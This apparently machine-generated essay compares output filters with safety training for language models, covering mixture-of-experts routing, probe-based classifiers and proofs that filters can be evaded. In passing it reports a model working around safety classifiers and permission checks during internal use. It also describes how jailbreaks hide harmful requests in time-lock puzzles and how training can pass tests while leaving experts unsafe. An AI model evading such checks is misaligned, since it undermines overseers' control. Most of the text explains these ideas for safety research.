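# Output-Level and Parameter-Level Safety: Must Safety Training Reach Every Part of a Model?

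## Two places to make a model safe: its outputs and its parameters

A large language model is a program that continues text. A developer who does not want it to give bomb-making instructions can intervene in two places. The developer can have a second program check the model's output and hold back harmful answers, or train the model itself until it refuses. Many developers do both.

This leaves open whether safety training must reach every part of a model. The parts it missed arguably wouldn't matter if the model never produced anything harmful, since only outputs affect the world. But a developer can test only a finite number of prompts, and people will send others, including some written to get around the safeguards. If the missed parts matter, it is because of these untested prompts or what someone might later do to the model.

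### Parameters, and how text comes out of them

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units called neurons. The strength of each connection between neurons is a number called a weight or parameter, and large models have billions of them. Training sets these numbers and they stay fixed afterwards, so a model uses the same parameters to write a recipe as it does to write a sonnet.

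The run from a prompt to a prediction is the forward pass. Software first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers then rework these lists in order. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the standard layer as two additions. If *h* is the list of numbers for the text so far, then

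$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\mathrm{next}} = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(h').$$

Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "it" can take in something from the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward block (FFN) then transforms each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_2\, f(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here each *W* is a grid of parameters, each *b* is a list of parameters, and *f* is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate numbers, such as *h*, are called activations. They change with the prompt, while the parameters stay the same.

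After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A refusal is the text that results when the parameters give a high probability to "Sorry" and then to the words that usually follow.

Training changes the parameters by small steps. A loss function measures how bad a prediction was, and calculus gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that one number moved a little. The collection of these rates is the gradient. A gradient step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

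$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta},$$

where *θ* is a parameter, *L* the loss and *η* a small step size. If changing a parameter would have made no difference to the loss on some example, its rate is zero and the example leaves it where it was. Much of what follows hangs on that fact.

### Safety training

Developers pretrain a model on a large body of text and then train it further. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. It has three common forms.

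Supervised fine-tuning uses written examples. A developer pairs a harmful request *x* with a suitable refusal *y* and trains the model to predict the refusal token by token. The loss is the one that Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, use for their refusal examples:

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x).$$

If a model gives the right first word of the refusal a probability of 2%, its loss on that word is about 3.9. At 90%, the loss is about 0.1.

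Reinforcement learning works on whole answers. In the version with human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model a specific response to copy. A reward indicates which of several responses is better and which to avoid.

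Preference optimisation does not use a separate reward model. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026). The training data are again pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected answer, with both changes measured relative to the probabilities before this training.

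Developers can use difficult examples with any of these methods. In adversarial training, they collect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request, and train the model to refuse those as well. They can also choose how many parameters to update. Some training runs update all of them, while a popular, more efficient method called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

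These losses depend on token probabilities or answer scores, and none has a term for a particular part of the network. Any parameter change that lowers them is therefore acceptable, wherever in the network it happens.

### The two kinds of safety

Output-level safety comes from checking and blocking what a model produces, without changing its parameters. Developers usually use a filter, a separate classifier that reads the prompt, the response or both and can block them. A filter that reads only prompts also counts as output-level safety, because it acts on text and leaves the model unchanged. Parameter-level safety comes from changing the parameters so that the model itself behaves safely.

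Other publications make much the same distinction in different terms. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) divides safeguards into internal ones, such as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and external ones, such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard classifiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that act during deployment. It counts removing dangerous material from the pretraining data as the first kind. This filtering affects the model's final parameters, but it is not safety training in the sense above.

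The same report distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A filter is another such component, so output-level safety belongs to the system, and someone who runs the model alone does not get it.

Some methods do not fit either definition neatly. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for reading such internal states because external guards cannot observe what happens inside the model. Like a filter, a probe leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it has information that a filter lacks. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, conclude that no filter external to a model's architecture and weights can achieve safety.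 A probe is not external in that sense, so their conclusion does not apply to probes without further argument.

Steering also changes a model's answers without changing its parameters. An engineer computes a direction in activation space, for example the average difference between activations on honest and on sycophantic text, and adds it to the activations while the model generates text.

Reinforcement learning yields parameter-level safety by these definitions, because it changes the parameters and the changes persist when the reward model is gone. It may look like a mixture as well, since the reward is a judgement about outputs. Barez and colleagues, who sort methods by what they look at, list safety training with filters and safety prompts as a "black-box" method because none of the three inspects or manipulates activations. The distinction between output-level and parameter-level safety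 depends instead on what a method changes.

Experimenters judge output-level and parameter-level safety by the same two measures. One is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer. This rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, plots developers' figures for success within ten attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process. If each attempt had a 5% chance of working and attempts were independent, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. The rate also depends on the judge, which is often another language model. Liang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o-mini to decide which answers were harmless.

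Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. This second measure is needed because a model that refuses everything, or a filter that blocks everything, has an attack success rate of zero.

### Dense models and mixture-of-experts models

The layers described so far belong to a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small component called the router selects only a few experts to process each token.

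The router is usually very simple. In the models that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) examines, it multiplies the token's activations by one grid of weights, adds a constant for each expert, and so obtains a score per expert. The *k* experts with the highest scores run. Some designs add shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses; *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes them as capturing common features, while the routed experts specialise. With *S* shared experts, the output of the layer for a token *x* is

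$$y(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{S} E^{\mathrm{shared}}_j(x) \; + \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

The second sum runs over only the chosen experts, and *g* is each one's weight, which the layer computes from the router's scores. Suppose there are four routed experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and *k* is 2. The top two run, and the other two contribute nothing. If the layer normalises the weights over the chosen experts, as in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. In a design without shared experts, the first sum disappears.

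Dividing a model's layers into experts saves computation, because the model can hold many more parameters than it uses for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change), has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them per token, about 11%. It runs 8 of the 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. GPT-OSS-20B uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters per token, running 4 of the 32 experts in each of its 24 layers.

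In a dense model, every parameter takes part in every answer, so training on a refusal example normally changes nearly all of them, if only slightly. Whether such a slight change counts as reaching a part of the model is a separate question. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that the router did not choose for a token had no influence on the output for that token, so its gradient there is zero. If the router never chose that expert for any token of the safety data, the safety loss did not change it, and the router may still send it tokens from a later prompt with unusual wording.

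Activating every expert once during safety training would not be enough either, because experts work in combination. Recent designs favour many small experts over a few large ones. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* compares a layer that picks 1 expert of 8 with one that picks 8 of 64. Both use an eighth of their routed experts, but the first layer has 8 possible selections and the second has about 4.4 billion. No safety dataset will cover every selection in even one layer of the second kind.

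Empirical evidence also supports this worry. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MESA* that safety capabilities in these models concentrate in few experts, which an attacker may be able to bypass. Liang and colleagues observed that training could improve a model's test results by steering harmful requests towards experts that were already safe, while leaving other experts uncorrected. On the tests, such a model looks the same as one whose experts have all improved.

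### Four claims

It is easy to slide from the observation that filters sometimes fail to the conclusion that safety training must reach the whole network. Several claims lie between the two, and they need separate evidence:

- Filters are enough.
- Developers must also train the parameters.
- Safety training must reach every part of the model.
- Full coverage shows that a model is safe.

Some designs assume, at least provisionally, that filters are enough. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes pipelines that treat the model as a powerful but potentially untrusted core and rely on the surrounding filters to enforce the safety constraints. Whether filters are enough may depend on who controls the deployment and how determined the attackers are, so the answer could differ between products.

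If filters are not enough, the obvious addition is to train the parameters for safety, though developers can also use probes and steering. The claim that a model needs safety training is also much weaker than the claim that all of its parameters need it. A developer could accept that the model itself must refuse and still think that training a tenth of its parameters is enough.

Research on mixture-of-experts models is divided on whether safety training must reach every parameter. According to a summary of *MESA*, its method spreads responsibility for safety over a broader set of selected experts, rather than using safety examples to train safety into all parameters. Liang and colleagues likewise favour repairing particular experts over updating the whole model. Both groups want safety training to reach more of the parts that matter for safety, but do not think it must reach every part of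 the model.

The last claim treats coverage, the share of a model's parts that safety training has reached, as evidence that the model is safe. It could be true or false whether or not training must reach every part. Full coverage could be necessary for safety but weak evidence of it, if training can reach a part without making it safe. Or it could be a reliable sign of safety in models that would have been just as safe with less. A single fully covered model that still answers harmful requests would refute the strict form of the claim, that full coverage guarantees safety. Testing the looser form, that higher coverage only makes safety more likely, would require comparing many models, with an agreed way of counting the parts that training has reached.

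## Filtering outputs: how it works and the case for it

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system uses a probe as well as text classifiers, so it isn't purely output-level.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

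The design starts from a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about which content is allowed and which is not. Anthropic generates synthetic conversations from these rules and fine-tunes a small language model to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. To change what the filter blocks, engineers edit the rules, generate new conversations and retrain the classifier.

An earlier version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. The response classifier never received the prompt, which loses information because a sentence can be harmless on its own but harmful as the answer to a particular question. The newer version uses a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then reads the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time together with the conversation so far, and it can stop an answer partway through. This needed no special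 training because the existing prompt classifier worked well when given the whole exchange. Running it took about 50% more compute because a larger classifier now had to read every response.

Most traffic is harmless, so running a compute-heavy classifier on all of it is wasteful. The next version was a cascade, in which a lighter classifier checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable there. The lighter classifier used about a third as much compute as the heavier one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average exchange therefore used 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43, times the compute of the heavier classifier, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that.

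The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so the probe only has to multiply them by a list of weights and add up the results:

$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b.$$

Here *ψ* is the list of activations from all layers at token *t*, and *w* and *b* are the probe's parameters. A standard function converts the score *z* into a probability of harm, so that a score of zero means 50%. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

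Training the probe takes some care. The labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe must give a score at every token. Two exchanges can share the same harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards 50% on that opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Anthropic therefore averages the scores over 16 tokens and weights the error at each position by

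$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where the bar marks the averaged score and *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions with low scores then count for almost nothing, while a confident false alarm counts heavily. The averaging also keeps a single odd token from setting off the alarm.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

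$$z_{\mathrm{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\mathrm{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\mathrm{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the result is −0.25, or a probability of about 44%, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score. On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the average exchange takes about 0.055 of the compute of a full classifier run instead of 0.43, which is the roughly eightfold saving the team reports.

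### What the filter costs, refuses and catches

Anthropic compared four versions of the system. Compute is measured relative to the earliest version, and a high-risk jailbreak is one that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Relative compute | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
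| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the compute added by the version in the first row, not of the compute needed to run the model. The original system had a reported overhead of 23% in 2025. If the version in the first row had about the same overhead, the newest one adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

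The refusal figure for the newest version comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the filter scored real traffic without acting on it. The figure includes any flagged queries that really were harmful, so false refusals made up at most 0.05% of queries. This is a large improvement on the 0.38% reported for the original system, but slightly worse than the rates for the two versions just before the newest.

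Even a low rate of wrong refusals blocks many harmless conversations when traffic is heavy. In most of its tests, Anthropic set the thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations produce 10,000 wrong refusals. If the same traffic also contained 100 harmful conversations and the classifier caught 99 of them, about 99% of the conversations it blocked would be harmless.

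To measure robustness, Anthropic offered outside testers bounties of up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across a set of forbidden questions. Language models graded the answers, counting an answer as harmful if it contained at least half the detail in an unguarded model's answer. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one high-risk jailbreak in the newest version and none that worked on all eight questions.

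At the earliest version's rate, testers would have found between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries. If discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%. Anthropic also changed the bounties and half of the questions between campaigns. The falling counts are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that each version is more robust than the last, and the reduction in compute is better supported. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

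### Probes on larger models

A probe reads the activations of one model, so every new model needs a new probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied how well probes work as models grow. They trained two kinds of probe, including the all-layer kind described above, on 20 open-weight models, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The six tasks included judging whether a statement is true and whether a request inside a jailbreak is harmful. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of examples, one with each label, in the wrong order, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

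On the truth task, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. The results lie close to the curve

$$E(N) = 0.15\, N^{-0.22},$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model cuts the error by about 14%. Larger models also need fewer labels. With *D* labels, the error is approximately

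$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 1,000 labels, this gives 0.44 for the smallest model, barely better than guessing, and 0.18 for the largest. The curves for other model families and tasks had much the same shape but different constants.

This helps the case for filters, since more capable models could do more harm and are also easier to monitor with a probe. But the error measure averages over all possible thresholds on a fixed test set. A deployed filter has to work at a strict threshold, with perhaps one false alarm in a thousand exchanges, and against people who change their prompts when one fails.

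### One set of weights, two products

The clearest real example of safety by filtering is a pair of products that Anthropic released in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is open only to vetted people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two share "identical model weights" and differ in their safeguards. The public announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, says the same.

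Fable's cybersecurity filter follows the design above. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers blocked requests in Fable's place.

The two products perform very differently on hacking tasks. With safeguards off, Mythos turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic reports no such score for Fable, because the filter fired consistently across all of Anthropic's hacking tests. Users who give Fable a hacking task get roughly the performance of Opus 4.8.

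The filter also lowers performance on some legitimate tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical command-line tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The two have the same parameters, so the safeguards probably caused the gap, though chance may have contributed. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the errors are independent, the 5.1-point gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, so its true size is quite uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards probably lower Fable's benchmark scores. In most cases a weaker model completed the blocked tasks, but on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, a blocked task scored zero.

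Gray Swan, an outside security company, tested Fable's filter by running an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions (those with both harmful and legitimate uses). The attacker obtained useful information on only two of the 200, both dual-use. Even so, Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

The shared model has already had extensive safety training, so none of this shows what a filter could do for a model without it. When Anthropic tested the model on harmful requests without the production filters or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), 94.67% of its responses were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat website, the figure was 99.53%. Fable's filter only has to deal with the harmful responses that remain.

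### The argument for output-level safety

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can do harm only through its outputs.
2. A filter can check those outputs before they take effect.
3. Developers can test and replace a filter without retraining the model.
4. So it need not matter if safety training missed some parts of the model.

Parameters do nothing until someone runs them, and a computation that ends in a refusal gives an attacker no help. Filters can also cover agents, which are models that run commands and send messages. Agents act by writing text that other software carries out, so a filter can check their commands too, provided the software waits for the verdict. A defender of filters has to restrict the argument to models that stay under the developer's control, since a stolen or open-weight copy runs with no filter attached. Anthropic accordingly lists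 security against weight theft among its protections, alongside the classifiers.

A filter can check an output only if the harm is visible in the text, and in biology it often isn't. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. An explanation of that work might help a pharmacologist or a poisoner, and reading it more closely doesn't reveal which of them asked.

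Anthropic responded by blocking much more than it considered dangerous. It launched Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist reported that asking "What is protein?" sent him to a weaker model. At launch, Anthropic said that a safeguard triggered in under 5% of sessions. The blocking is less disruptive because users still get an answer from the fallback model, and vetted scientists can apply for access with looser restrictions. So a filter can handle ambiguous outputs, but only by blocking some useful ones or by relying on identity checks, which go beyond reading outputs. According to impossibility results such as that of Ball and colleagues, no external filter can be safe in general, though a developer may settle for one that stops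 nearly all attacks.

The model may also work against the checks. During internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It did so to complete the user's task rather than to pursue an independent aim. Monitoring caught these cases, which partly answers this concern, but the reported rate excludes any cases that monitoring missed.

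The third premise has the best practical support. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5, which prompted the US government to impose export controls in June 2026. Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July with a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In August it announced that it had rewritten the rules for biology and retrained that classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic does not describe retraining Fable 5 itself for this.

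New training, by contrast, doesn't reliably preserve old refusals. On the harmful requests described above, Mythos 5 gave harmless responses 97.09% of the time, and its successor did so 94.67% of the time. In longer conversations, the successor was also worse in a few areas, including biological weapons, though Anthropic reports that the production safeguards helped make up for this.

A replacement filter can also introduce new errors, however. The July classifier flagged more harmless coding requests than the one before it. Tests of a filter, like tests of a model, can't cover every input. Even a good classifier doesn't help if the software around it fails, and Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in their infrastructure had let attacks through. Filtering's advantage is therefore one of degree. A filter has one narrow job, and engineers can measure its misses and false alarms on the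 same data every time they change it.

If all three premises held without exception, the conclusion would follow, because a text classifier works the same way whichever parameters produced the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, an answer from an expert that safety training never changed gets the same check as any other. A probe may be less dependable, since such an expert could produce activations unlike those in the probe's training data. But no filter catches everything. If a filter misses one harmful answer in a hundred, the untrained parts matter in proportion to the number of harmful answers they produce.

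### When two layers fail together

This suggests using both layers. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and its filter catches 99% of harmful answers. Then 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get a harmful answer. If the model refused nothing, the same filter would let through 1%.

The multiplication is correct only if the filter's 99% holds for the particular requests that the model fails to refuse:

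$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model fails}).$$

A developer who measured the 99% on a general set of harmful exchanges has to assume that the failures are independent, meaning that the filter is no more likely to miss a request when the model has failed to refuse it. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the model answers 1,000, and the filter would miss 100 if the model answered all 10,000. If the failures are independent, about 10 of those 100 are among the 1,000 that the model answers, which gives the 0.1%. If all 100 are among the 1,000, then 100 harmful answers get out, or 1%, the same rate as if the model refused nothing.

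The model and the filter are likely to share some failures. A developer may train both on similar examples, so that a topic missing from one set is missing from the other. Anthropic's text classifier is a fine-tuned Claude model, and related models may share blind spots. An unusually worded request can be hard for both. Attackers also search for these shared failures by keeping only the prompts that get past both layers.

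The nearest evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared different filters' scores on the same jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. The team chose the weights for each combination on the test set, which probably inflates the results slightly. This evidence supports building layers that draw on different information. Because the study compared only filters, it doesn't directly measure how often a filter misses the same requests that its model fails to refuse.

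Developers can avoid the assumption by testing the model and filter together and counting the harmful answers that get through, as Anthropic's bounty programme did. They can also make the two fail together less often than chance would predict by training the filter on the model's known failures. For example, the July classifier for Fable 5 targeted a jailbreak that had already worked.

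## The case against relying on filters alone

Testing a model together with its filter shows only how they handle the attacks in the test. The case against relying on filters alone rests on three situations that such tests can leave out. An attacker could disguise a request so well that no fast filter recognises it. Someone with a copy of the parameters could run the model without a filter. An agent could do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

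### Puzzles that a filter has no time to solve

A filter usually has much less computing power than the model it guards, because a filter as large as the model would roughly double the computing power needed for every answer. Ball and colleagues used this difference to prove that some models cannot have a reliable prompt filter.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle is like a box that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number *r*, squares it, divides by a large number *n* and keeps the remainder, then repeats this until there have been *t* squarings. The solution is

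$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut. They chose *n* as the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*, so they can replace the enormous exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* is 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then gets the same answer from 2^4 = 16 with two squarings. Even with primes of hundreds of digits and *t* in the billions, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, but decades of experience support the assumption.

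Theorem 1 concerns a prompt filter that must let most innocent prompts through. Its designers can query the model while building the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. The innocent prompts must come from a source varied enough to carry hidden information. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any such source, there are an altered model and an attacker whose prompts get harmful answers from it. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than the altered model can tell the attacker's prompts from the innocent ones.

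The proof relies on the random numbers used to pick each token when a language model writes text. The team designed a way of picking tokens that lets a reader recover those numbers from the finished text. The attacker generates a prompt this way, but replaces the random numbers with a disguised puzzle and a harmful request encrypted under the puzzle's solution. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, these look like random numbers, so the prompt looks innocent. The altered model recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A much faster filter that could spot these prompts would provide a way to break the puzzle early, which the proof assumes is impossible. On innocent prompts, the altered model nearly always behaves exactly like the original.

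Theorem 4 concerns filters that read both the prompt and the answer. For every model, there are an altered model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that the altered model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original's outputs. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, but it holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. This time the proof hides the puzzle in the output and makes it take too long for the filter to solve. The measure of harm rates the output by what the solved puzzle contains. It stands for what an output eventually does in the world, and neither the filter nor the model has access to it.

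*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) deals with undecidable policies, rules for which no algorithm can give the right verdict on every output. Any guard for such a policy, however fast, must block some acceptable outputs or pass some forbidden ones, even if the guard is a language model. This result gives no obvious reason to prefer training to filtering, since a trained model also runs an algorithm when it decides whether to refuse.

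### From a possible model to a real one

The theorems establish that certain models exist. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, that the altered model is a new construction. Theorem 1 therefore does not show that attackers can jailbreak any particular model already in use.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses which looked artificial in theory have often turned up later in practice. They cite a 2016 attack on contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, in which a flaw of this kind cost over $60 million. In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), they add that an outside party who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, so one exception is enough to rule it out. This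 argument is convincing for a regulator who has to trust someone else's model, but less so for a developer who only needs a filter for a model it trained itself.

Real models share some of the weakness. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an experiment by Jaiden Fairoze and his collaborators, who hid harmful requests in a simple puzzle that models could solve and their filters could not. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok passed the requests on, and the models answered. Ball and colleagues interpret this as a failure of safety mechanisms inside the models. If they are right, the experiment is evidence against trained refusals at least as much as against filters, because the models decoded the requests and answered anyway.

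It is also unclear how many fewer steps a filter must take than the model for the proof to apply. If the model takes about *t* steps per token, the proof covers filters that take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps per token, only filters limited to well under a million steps would be certain to fail. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4, a widely used filter, has around 12 billion parameters, and that models such as GPT-5 are significantly larger. A filter could be a hundredth of the model's size and still be too powerful for the theorem to apply. However, solving a time-lock puzzle requires many consecutive steps, and real filters can take relatively few. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* points out that a filter typically gets a few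 calls to a model or a light classifier, while the model being filtered can work through long chains of reasoning.

Theorem 1 is also less damaging to a system that filters both prompts and outputs. In its proof, the altered model answers the hidden request just as the original model would have answered an undisguised one. If that answer contains readable bomb-making instructions, an output filter can still catch it. A cascade that checks only prompts lacks this safeguard, and if its lightweight first stage passes a disguised prompt, the prompt never reaches the more powerful classifier.

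Theorem 4 covers output filters, but it assumes the harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of the difficult case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A model might also encode an answer so that a patient user can unlock it later but a filter can't. Ordinary instructions for making a weapon, by contrast, help an attacker only if the attacker can understand them, and a filter built with the same knowledge could recognise them.

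Neither theorem covers a filter that reads the model's internals. The altered model in Theorem 1 has to decrypt the harmful request before it can answer, so the decrypted request must appear somewhere in its computation. A probe applied at the right place and time wouldn't have to solve the puzzle, though it might still fail to detect the request. *Safety Beyond the Interface* gives a more practical reason to monitor the internals. In a prompt injection, the planted instructions redirect the model's attention before an output filter has any text to check.

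Theorem 1 also doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald set such filters aside for three reasons: anyone who had one could use it instead of the untrusted model, the filter would itself need to be made safe, and the proof doesn't extend to this case, because reasoning about it requires looking inside the model. The first reason assumes the filter can do the model's job, but a classifier trained only to judge harm can't write software or answer questions, however large it is. The need to make the filter safe is a more serious problem, since attackers might design prompts that fool even an equally powerful filter.

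In the published version, Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its internals. This goes somewhat beyond what they prove. Theorem 1 shows that much weaker prompt filters fail for some models, but it does not establish whether filters of intermediate strength also fail. The theorems also do not show that a filter with comparable resources and access to the model's internals would succeed.

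### Why this does not require training every parameter

Even if no external filter is good enough, it doesn't follow that safety training must reach every parameter. The construction behind Theorem 1 gives some support to training. The altered model decrypts a request and passes it to the original model, so the attack fails if the original would refuse the same request in plain text. This is a good reason to train a model to refuse, but it concerns the model's behaviour and would hold equally well if the refusal came from a tenth of the parameters. A developer who found the added decryption routine could also remove it without changing the rest of the model.

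Ball and colleagues argue that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, meaning that a safe system can't consist of a powerful, untrusted model with a weaker judge outside it. This objection doesn't apply to a model whose own judgement depends on a few layers that process every request. Their theorems treat the model as a single program with a running time and have no terms for layers, experts or individual weights, so they don't show how much of the model a developer has to train.

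### Models that run without a filter

Filters also fail when someone running an open-weight model doesn't want one, because they can leave it out, however accurate it is.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous help such models can give once someone has removed their safeguards. They define the safety gap as the difference in a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" before and after removal. Because a test with real weapons questions and expert answers would itself be dangerous to publish, the team estimated these capabilities from two safer measurements. One is accuracy *a* on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but test related knowledge. The other is compliance *c*, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers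 instead of refusing. The gap is then

$$\text{gap} = a_{\text{removed}}\, c_{\text{removed}} - a_{\text{intact}}\, c_{\text{intact}}.$$

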